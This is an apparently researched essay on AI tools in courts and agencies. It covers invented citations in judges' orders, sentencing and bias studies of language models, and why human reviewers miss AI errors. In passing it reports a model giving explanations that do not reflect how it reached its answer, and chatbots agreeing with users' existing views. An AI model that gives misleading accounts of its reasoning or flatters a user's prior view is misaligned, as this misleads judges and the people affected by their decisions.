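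In a third version, GPT-4o was told to decide as a legal realist in the case where the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. It upheld the conviction every time, as it did when told to be a formalist. Only the explanation changed. It now included passages on accountability and the realities of modern war, policy reasons that were evidently not needed for the result.

This matters legally because a decision maker must give the real reasons for a decision. A judge can still treat an AI explanation as an argument, test each step and adopt it if it is sound. But the explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached its recommendation, and asking the model why it gave an answer only produces another explanation of the same kind. Suttle and Lillis occasionally saw a visible mismatch, where a model's reasoning favoured one party but it named the other as the winner.

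### Certainty and hidden value judgments

*Silicon Formalism* reports Posner and Saran's second experiment, which used a routine car accident case that 61 US federal judges had already decided. A passenger was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped awards for such losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one state and both people lived in the other, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied.

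Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place of the accident. The other half were set in South Dakota, where judges apply a more flexible standard and ask which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The original experiment treated the law of the state where both people lived as the correct answer under that standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

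The gap may exaggerate the judges' errors. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard gives only one right answer, because it also tells judges to consider where the injury and the conduct took place. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and dismissed the shared home state as trivial by comparison. If that was a lawful view, GPT-5's unanimous answers make a contested point look settled, and a judge who ran the question 25 times to test the answer would become more confident for no good reason.

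GPT-5 concluded one of its opinions with "Nebraska therefore has the greater interest in the measure of damages". The word "therefore" presents a judgment as a deduction. Someone has to decide how much weight to give Nebraska's interest in two of its residents and Kansas's interest in an accident on its roads. The opinion did not mention that this choice was worth $500,000 to the injured woman. Human judges can hide such choices too. They applied the Kansas cap on damages in only 31% of cases, although the expected answer called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought the cap unjust.

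Words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" hide value judgments just as easily. Imagine that an inspector finds a street trader's refrigerator at 9°C when the limit is 5°C. The trader repairs it that afternoon, has no earlier violations and supports a family from the stall. The law allows any proportionate suspension of up to a year. An AI draft reads:

> Given the risk to public health, a six-month suspension is proportionate.

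The temperature, the limit and the legal power are all correct. But the sentence leaves out whether a week's suspension would protect customers just as well, and what six months without income would do to the family. The same file would also support "Given the prompt repair, a one-week suspension is proportionate." No source can show which is right, so the official has to compare the options and explain the choice.

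### Consistency is not correctness

A model that treats similar cases alike has an advantage over a group of judges who do not, but it can be consistently wrong. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 followed the law in every South Dakota case and in none of the Wyoming cases, apparently because it always preferred the state where both people lived. Repeating the Wyoming question would have produced the same mistake.

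The problem takes another form in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model that does better on this measure must be closer to any plausible one.

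A model can be closer than individual judges to the judges' average sentence without being closer to the right sentence. Suppose three judges impose four, six and eight years, and a model always predicts five. The average is six, so the model misses it by one year and the judges miss it by 1.33 years on average. By the study's measure, the model is more accurate. But if the right sentence is eight years, the model is wrong by three years, while the judges are wrong by two on average and one of them is exactly right. The judges' average can also contain a shared bias, in which case being close to it does not make a sentence better.

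A model can be consistent and still treat people unequally. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. One parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking, depression or violence towards the other parent. One version of the case called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent 1 and Parent 2.

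The largest difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave the parent with the problem an average of 48.9% of the time if it was Eve, but 31.3% if it was Adam. Part of that gap could reflect the facts, since Eve had taken parental leave and earned less. But in the neutral version, Parent 2, whose circumstances were identical to Eve's, received 34.5%, so the name seems to have added about 14 percentage points. Adam and Parent 1 received almost the same share. With Llama 3.3, Eve received no more time than Parent 2.

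These results are preliminary because the models were small or older and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. One figure is also hard to believe. When Eve repeatedly hurt the children, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave her an average of 66.6% of the time, while Parent 2 received 2.9% for the same behaviour. Some answers may have listed the parents' shares in the opposite order, but the researchers generally did not keep the full text needed to check.

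If the effect is real, a judge would be unlikely to notice it in a single case. A recommendation that gives a mother with a drinking problem 30% of the parenting time can cite the right article of the Czech Civil Code and describe the family accurately. To find out whether her sex affected the figure, someone would have to change the names, keep everything else the same and rerun the case several times.

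## What happened when courts and agencies issued documents with AI errors?

Judges and officials have issued documents containing cases, quotations and people that an AI system invented. The fullest account of how this happens comes from Mississippi, where one judge's order led to questions from the US Senate and then a ruling by an appeals court.

### Judge Wingate's restraining order

In April 2025 Mississippi's legislature passed House Bill 1193, which stops public schools from requiring diversity training, running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes or discussing certain listed "divisive concepts". A group of teachers, students and parents sued. On July 20 Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985, issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law while he considered a longer-lasting order.

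Wingate (2025) later explained in a letter that a law clerk had drafted the order with help from Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from the pages it finds. The clerk used it to compile public information from the docket, the court's official log of the case. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one went onto the docket without that review. Wingate did not say in the letter whether he had read the order before it was docketed.

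The appeal court later listed what was wrong with the order, as reported by Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, and by Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The order:

- named 11 plaintiffs who had never been in the case, including the Mississippi Library Association
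- named two state officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them
- claimed, with no evidence, that the law had already led three universities or colleges to cancel DEI programmes
- quoted four phrases from the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it
- cited declarations, which are sworn written statements, from four people who "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist"

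Software that looks up case citations would probably have missed all five of these errors, because none of them is a fake case. A clerk could have caught them by comparing the list of parties with the complaint, searching the text of the law for the four phrases, and looking for the four declarations in the file.

The state's lawyers noticed within two days and asked the court to clarify the order. On July 23 the court took the original off the docket and replaced it with a corrected version, backdated to July 20. The state then asked the court to restore the original to the docket, marked as superseded. The court refused on August 1 and called the mistakes "clerical".

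Wingate explained in his letter that by "clerical" he meant that staff had failed to confirm some information, and that the core legal reasoning was sound. He said he had removed the original order because he did not want anyone, especially people without lawyers, to cite it in later cases. That concern is sensible, but a clear label on the old order would have addressed it. Removing the order also made it harder for anyone to examine what had gone wrong. The appeal judges wrote that they were "lucky" the state had attached a copy to a later motion, because they would not otherwise have had one.

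The corrected version still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly from the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same July, but Wingate's letter, written three months later, doesn't mention it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* summarises the state's complaints, none of which concerned a fake case. Wingate's chambers probably fixed the errors the state had complained about and did not check the rest. A reader who finds several fabrications in a document needs to check every other statement in it too.

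### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case, in place of the restraining order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) finds that the law conflicted with the First Amendment and that enforcing it would cause irreparable harm. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. The inventions that the appeal judges later listed came from the July restraining order and the version that replaced it, but the state was appealing against the August injunction, so the judges had to consider whether errors in one order could discredit a later one. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the inventions "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning".

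On October 22, 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to reassign the case to another judge. Smith, writing for himself and one colleague, called the proceedings a "botch job" and the errors "extraordinarily grave", and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained the orders, so she agreed to the reassignment without adopting the majority's reasons for it.

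Reassigning a case in this way is rare. The majority based its ruling partly on the inventions and partly on its holding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. An appeal court can vacate an injunction for such a misreading alone, so it is unclear whether the plaintiffs would have kept theirs if the July order had contained no inventions. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it gave the next judge ten pages of guidance on how to interpret it.

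The plaintiffs were the most affected, though they had nothing to do with the clerk's use of AI. They lost the injunction after more than a year. According to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), they had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court denied the request.

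### Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had a similar problem that summer but handled it differently. Investors in the drug company CorMedix claimed that its directors and officers had misled them about efforts to get a treatment for catheter-related infections approved. On June 30, 2025, Neals's chambers issued an opinion refusing to dismiss the case.

A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. Neals (2025) wrote that this broke the school's rules and his chambers' rules, which he had given staff only orally. As in Mississippi, an early draft went onto the docket by mistake, before the usual review.

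The opinion stood for three weeks. On July 22 a lawyer for the company wrote to the court about quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited judgments, and cases whose outcomes the opinion misreported. The misreported outcomes were especially serious because Neals was deciding whether to dismiss this case. The opinion described courts as refusing to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed, which made his decision look better supported than it was.

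Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and removed it from public view. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he issued a new one in late August, again refusing to dismiss the case. A footnote acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". As Neals quotes it, the footnote does not mention AI.

After withdrawing the opinion, Neals's chambers had about a month to write a sound one. Wingate's chambers replaced the faulty order almost at once, and the new version still contained a fake case. Wingate had more reason to act quickly, because withdrawing the restraining order without a replacement would have let the state enforce the law. But he could have issued a short order that kept the law blocked and promised full reasons later.

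Neals reached the same result twice, which is some evidence that the errors did not decide the case. The evidence isn't strong, because a judge who has already announced a result may find it hard to start afresh.

### The new rules in each chambers

Both judges described their new rules in letters written in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley had asked what went wrong. Wingate adopted two:

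- A second law clerk independently reviews every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it goes to the judge.
- Staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

Neals also made two changes:

- A written policy forbids clerks and interns to use generative AI for legal research or for drafting opinions and orders.
- Chambers strengthened its existing review of draft opinions, though the letter gives no details.

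Wingate's printing rule would have exposed the *Cousins* citation, because the case does not exist and could not have been printed, but not the invented plaintiffs or declarations, which a reviewer has to check against the court's own file. Printing a case also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, although having the pages makes it easier to check a quotation or an outcome.

Neals's ban would prevent these errors if everyone obeyed it, but the intern had already disobeyed two bans. Putting the rule in writing removes the excuse of not having heard it, but doesn't help a reviewer recognise AI text from someone who ignores it. Bloomberg Government reports that other judges and some law professors thought the ban was the wrong response and that chambers would gain more by adopting the technology. Neals accepted that ordinary research tools now contain AI features that users can't avoid. Both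 judges noted that their citation-checking software has such features and that clerks review its results.

In letters dated a day apart, the two judges wrote, in almost the same words, that an early draft had skipped the standard review and should not have been docketed. Neither judge described a new control on who can post a document to the docket or what has to happen first. A rule barring staff from filing anything until the judge has approved that exact version in writing would address the cause they both gave.

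Both drafts skipped review, so these cases also don't show whether the usual review would have caught the errors. In the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk before the clerk writes a first draft. In her own chambers, she then went through that draft very carefully and often edited it heavily. A judge who works this way should notice an unfamiliar plaintiff but may miss a false quotation from a real case.

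The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on July 31, 2025, after both faulty decisions. The office told Grassley that the guidance recommends independently verifying everything AI produces (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

### A proposed order with fake cases

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the AI text appears to have come from one of the parties. A husband in Georgia had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that she had not been properly notified. The judge refused and signed an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases.

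Neither the husband's lawyer nor the court had looked up the fake cases cited in the order. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The judges thought generative AI had probably produced the citations, but they made no finding on how the fake cases got into the order.

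Judges in many US courts routinely sign orders that the winning side drafted, often with few changes. This saves time, and judges do it on the assumption that a lawyer will not invent the law. It also removes the usual separation between the person who argues a point and the person who checks it. A judge who does not know a case cited in a proposed order should have someone find it before signing, as with a case cited in a brief.

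### Can a decision stand if its citations are fake?

Indian courts have disagreed about what to do when a ruling contains AI errors. In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, rejected objections to a report about a disputed property, citing four judgments that were all fake. The losing side discovered this and challenged the order in the state's High Court. The judge explained that this was a first attempt at using an AI tool and that the citations had seemed genuine. The High Court warned against relying on AI in this way but let the order stand because it thought the judge had applied the right legal principles.

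India's Supreme Court took a harsher view in February 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*. In an interim order, it described a decision based on fake judgments as misconduct, not simply an error in decision-making. It was concerned with how the judge had reached the decision, whatever the merits of the result. It stopped the trial court from acting on the property report while it considered the wider problem.

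The High Court's approach has practical advantages. Appeal courts often uphold a decision despite a mistake that made no difference, since rehearing a case takes the parties' time and money. If a fake case supports a rule that dozens of real cases also support, an appeal court can cite a real one and uphold the decision.

The Supreme Court is concerned because a judge's reasons are supposed to show how the judge decided. If the cited judgments do not exist, the judge cannot have read them, and the appeal court can only guess what persuaded the judge. Similarly, an Argentine chamber annulled the Chubut robbery conviction because it could not follow the judge's own reasoning. Judges would also have less reason to check for errors if appeal courts always upheld decisions with correct results.

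It seems most useful to judge invented material by its role in the decision. A fake citation for an undisputed rule may not affect the result. The error in Wingate's order is hard to describe as clerical because it involved a fact that the legal test depends on. A US court grants a restraining order only if the plaintiffs are likely to suffer irreparable harm without one, and the unsupported claim about cancelled DEI programmes was evidence of that harm.

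### Documents from agencies

The same problem appeared in an Indian tax officer's decision about one company, KMG Wires. The company had declared an income of about 31 million rupees, and in March 2025 the officer assessed it at about 279 million, relying on three court decisions that do not exist. The officer also wrote that one supplier had not answered a request for information, although it had replied with invoices and other documents.

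The company challenged the assessment, and in October 2025 the Bombay High Court set it aside and sent the matter back. The court told the officer to give the company a hearing and advance notice of any judgments the officer meant to use. It also warned officials who exercise such powers not to rely blindly on AI results. Anyone checking the assessment would have exposed the fabrication by looking up the three decisions, but would have had to open the file to find the supplier's reply.

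Other faulty documents were reports meant to inform policy. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written, and found more invented references. The review also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme.

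Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but replacing the references afterwards does not show that the original conclusions rested on sound evidence, because someone may have looked for real sources to support conclusions already written.

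The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø supported a plan to close schools with a report that cited invented research, so parents who objected were arguing against evidence that did not exist. In March 2025, journalists at NRK, the public broadcaster, could not trace 11 of the report's 18 sources. One was a book that its supposed author had never written. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI, apologised and put the plan on hold.

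A report like this can affect thousands of people, but none of them has as strong a reason to check it as a company facing a large tax bill. Rudge happened to know his colleague's work, and the NRK journalists chose to check. An agency could make the same kind of check before publishing a report it commissioned, by asking someone who did not write it to open every source.

### Only the errors that someone noticed

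In all of these incidents, someone outside the body that issued the document found the error. The losing side found it in the court cases and the tax case, and an academic or a journalist found it in the policy reports. In *FJL v TGO*, too, the appellant's lawyers found the discrepancies in the acting judge's citations. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, law professor Josh Blackman advises anyone who loses a case to check the decision for invented material, which costs less than an appeal.

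Internal review may catch many errors that the public never hears about, such as a fake case that a clerk finds in a draft and deletes, so the known errors do not show that it fails. As an invented example, suppose that AI puts serious errors into 100 draft decisions, internal review catches 80, and outsiders notice 5 of the remaining 20. The public would know of only those five, even though internal reviewers had caught 16 times as many. The other 15 faulty decisions would still be in force.

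Like the filings in Charlotin's database, the known examples are a poor guide to which errors are most common, because invented cases and people are the easiest to prove. The people who catch errors are also unusual. Mississippi's attorney general and CorMedix's lawyers had the time and skill to check a decision line by line. An applicant without a lawyer who is refused benefits may recognise a false statement about her own life, but is unlikely to know whether a cited ruling exists.

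Nobody seems to be collecting the figures that would fill these gaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley that it knew only "anecdotally" of judges acting on suspected AI use in court filings and did not track such action nationally. Blackman reads this as an admission that the office keeps no count of withdrawn opinions. The statement is about parties' filings, so it doesn't quite establish that, but the letter also gives no count of judges' own errors.

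## Why do trained reviewers miss AI errors?

The people who issued these documents had the skill to find the errors in them. Psychologists have studied for decades why competent people overlook a machine's mistakes, and they have found several causes. These causes can occur together but have different remedies. Most of the experiments used scores or simple verdicts, and few of the participants were judges.

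### Taking the machine's word

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence. A clerk who reads in an AI memo that an appeal court upheld a judgment has no obvious reason to look up the appeal. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient.

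RisCanvi is a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with its rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials probably don't know the 18% figure, because the system does not display it.

Such a low rate of disagreement does not prove deference, because a second person has to validate any change to a rating, and a busy official may leave a doubtful rating alone to avoid that extra step.

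### The pull of a first answer

A number can influence a decision even if the decision maker knows it is worthless. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's estimates stay close to a figure they have just considered. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, tested it on legal professionals.

In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Participants who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences, even though the instructions said plainly that the number was random.

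In another experiment, the participants got the number by throwing dice loaded to give a three or a nine. Each participant wrote the result down as the prosecutor's demand in months, said whether it was too high or too low, and then chose a sentence. The sentences averaged about five months after a low throw and eight after a high one, a difference half as large as the six-month gap between the demands. Yet 79% of the participants had called the demand irrelevant to their decision. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the participants as junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal courts, although popular accounts often say they were judges.

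Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences. Defence lawyers, whose job was to oppose the prosecutor's demand, also moved their recommendations towards it, apparently without realising.

A number seems to sway reviewers by changing which arguments come to mind. In the fourth study of "Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences", participants thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. A judge who reads "nine months" in an AI draft may therefore reconsider the whole file and sincerely find good reasons for a long sentence.

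Later reviews support the main finding, but their evidence on experience is less certain. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the anchor moved decisions by a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.58). They found signs that journals may have favoured positive results, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects the size of the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results from many fields, found a large effect even after correcting for unpublished studies. The effect was smaller or absent for numbers that people just happened to see, so a recommended sentence is more likely to influence a judge than a docket number on the same page.

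### Judging before or after the AI

Agudo and colleagues tested whether an AI's verdict works as an anchor too. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain, nearly all without legal experience, judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

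Half of the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had seen its rating.

That advantage did not last. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure of a correct answer, and few in either group accepted the AI's rating. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 accepted it and 32 gave the right answer, so the remaining 32 chose "medium".

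A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence, produced the same pattern. Participants who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating put innocent defendants' probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the rating first. But once both groups had seen the AI's answers, only about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

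Forming a view before seeing the AI's output therefore improves a person's initial judgment, but doesn't stop them from abandoning it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI offer a second opinion, and someone else resolve any disagreement. Their experiments did not test this arrangement.

### Polish, haste and rare errors

Readers often judge the quality of a text by how well it is written. This worked tolerably when a person had to do the research before producing ten pages with correct citations, but a language model can write those pages without doing the research. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025), people read a model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. These readers were members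 of the public, and judges may be harder to impress, but judges also rely on good prose as a sign of good work from their clerks.

Reviewers who are short of time skip checks they know how to do. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, said in the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If a memo cites 12 cases and reading the relevant part of each takes 10 minutes, checking the citations takes two hours. A judge who receives 20 such memos a week would spend 40 hours checking citations.

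Reviewers also become less vigilant when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A clerk who has checked 200 sound citations may check the next one less carefully.

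A more accurate AI tool can leave fewer undetected errors overall, even though reviewers are more likely to miss each one. If the miss rates from the luggage task applied to 1,000 citations, reviewers would miss 16 of the 100 errors from a tool that gets 10% wrong, and three of the 10 errors from a tool that gets 1% wrong. Legal work is unlikely to produce those exact rates, because finding an object in an image of luggage is a very different task from noticing that a judgment does not support a claim.

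### Advice that fits what the reader already thinks

An alert reviewer may still check selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to distinguish this habit from general deference to machines. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison does not rule out that people relied too much on both.

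The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

Their third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, officials can resist selective adherence, but it is unclear how long the effect of a scandal lasts.

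Police officers were less resistant in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), which gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition. Relying on intuition lets officers correct some faulty recommendations, but it may also keep a fair system from correcting an officer's prejudice.

Selective checking is a particular problem with chatbots because they tend to agree with their users. Suppose a judge doubts an asylum applicant's story and asks a chatbot to list the story's inconsistencies. The chatbot lists five, one of which rests on a misread date. Because the list supports the judge's impression, the judge has less reason to check the date than if the chatbot had called the story consistent.

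### What judges do with risk scores

Studies of real courts have found little sign that judges defer to scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the scores that US judges see when deciding bail, sentences and parole. The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial, which covered 1,891 bail cases. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, in only some of them.

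In one trial, judges who received a risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They were not significantly more or less likely than judges without the score to release people who went on to reoffend, or to restrict people who would not have. The 70% is hard to interpret on its own, because judges would often have made the same decision without the score. But the trial suggests that the score neither greatly harmed nor greatly helped the decisions.

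Other studies in the review also found that judges often override scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence weakened over the years, whereas growing complacency would have strengthened it. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment after courts introduced such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Overriding a score helps only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. In one study in the review, which covered 62 judges, those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave.

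The Virginia tool also shows how hard it is to tell a good override from a bad one. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. The tool recommended alternatives to prison, such as probation, for offenders it rated low-risk. Its recommendations made these offenders 16% more likely to avoid prison for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny.

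About 14% of offenders committed another crime when the tool and the judge both favoured an alternative to prison, compared with 25.71% when the tool recommended an alternative but the judge chose prison. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, concludes that following the tool reduces both imprisonment and reoffending.

The gap between 14% and 25.71% does not prove that the judges were wrong. They may have used facts that the tool did not have to imprison people who were already more likely to reoffend. Prison itself may also have made those people more likely to reoffend. Another study of Virginia's tool, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, estimated that always following the tool would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

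Judges rejected the tool's recommendations of probation more often for Black offenders than for white offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative to prison, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. The overrides therefore contributed to unequal treatment, even though judges have the power to override partly to protect defendants from unfair scores.

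### Rejecting advice that is right

An overcautious reviewer makes the opposite mistake by rejecting correct advice. In a US experiment, 225 people recruited online predicted whether real defendants from Florida would reoffend. COMPAS, the risk score considered in *State v. Loomis*, was right for 65% of defendants. Participants without the score were right 54.2% of the time, and those who saw it 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the score would have done much better by copying it, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice.

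A third group saw the score and a warning about possible racial bias, based on language the *Loomis* court recommended. The warning did not make them better at deciding when to trust the score. Their accuracy was 53.5%, not significantly different from that of people who saw only the score.

The same researchers then raised or lowered each score by three points. Participants who saw the raised scores rated the defendants' risk at 5.96 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.88 for those who saw the lowered scores. People's ratings can evidently move towards a machine's score even when they use that score badly.

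A general warning to be careful can make reviewers reject more AI output without making them better at telling good output from bad. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI summaries contain a serious error. Before a warning, an official rejects three of the faulty summaries and five of the sound ones. Afterwards, the official is more suspicious of everything and rejects six faulty summaries and 25 sound ones. The official catches three more errors but also rejects 20 more sound summaries, and has to redo that work by hand, which risks new mistakes.

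An instruction such as "compare every date with the interview transcript" works differently from a general warning. The comparison gives the official new information about each summary, because sound summaries will pass and faulty ones will often fail. General warnings do not seem to help against anchoring either. Englich cites experiments in which telling people about the effect in advance did not reduce it.

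Rejecting good advice can do as much legal harm as accepting bad advice. If a judge rejects an AI memo because of a clumsy sentence, and the memo was the only document to mention the controlling case, the judgment may be wrong.

### Explanations and links to evidence

Asking an AI system to explain its advice may not help reviewers spot its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green points to evidence that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. In the experiment with Dutch police officers, *‘Just like I thought’* found that explanations neither raised nor lowered trust.

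Links to sources seem to work better. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people to answer questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). When the model explained its answers, participants relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

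The difference is probably how easily a reader can check the answer. A link takes the reader to something the model did not write, while the model's explanation may be as wrong as its answer. But explanations can also make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with AI help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much less work to verify. For example, a highlighted route through a difficult maze is quick to check.

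A judge can check a claim more easily when the AI output links to the paragraph that supports it. If the link opens the first page of an 80-page judgment, the judge still has to find the passage. A reader who never opens the link may feel reassured just because a source exists. Links also don't reveal cases or testimony that the output omits.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Reviewers accept an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and add their own biases when they override it.

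The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a policy that relies on a person to catch the errors lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it. In *Loomis*, the court accepted a secret formula partly because the judge remained free to disagree with the score. That freedom does little to justify using the scores if judges can't tell which ones are wrong. The agency and the vendor can also blame the person who signed the decision when something goes wrong.

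Green wants institutions to take more of the responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only with approval.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and think that this should ease lawyers' worries about automation bias. Their finding is a good answer to the claim that judges rubber-stamp scores, but not to Green's wider claim. A judge who often overrides the tool, but no more accurately than the tool itself, is not correcting its errors, and the randomised bail trial found no improvement.

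A stronger counterexample, which Green himself mentions, comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A software fault made some risk scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding one could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the call and the family's records, so they had independent grounds for doubting it. People can catch errors in these conditions, which supports Green's demand for evidence about each form of oversight more than it supports a general belief that oversight fails.

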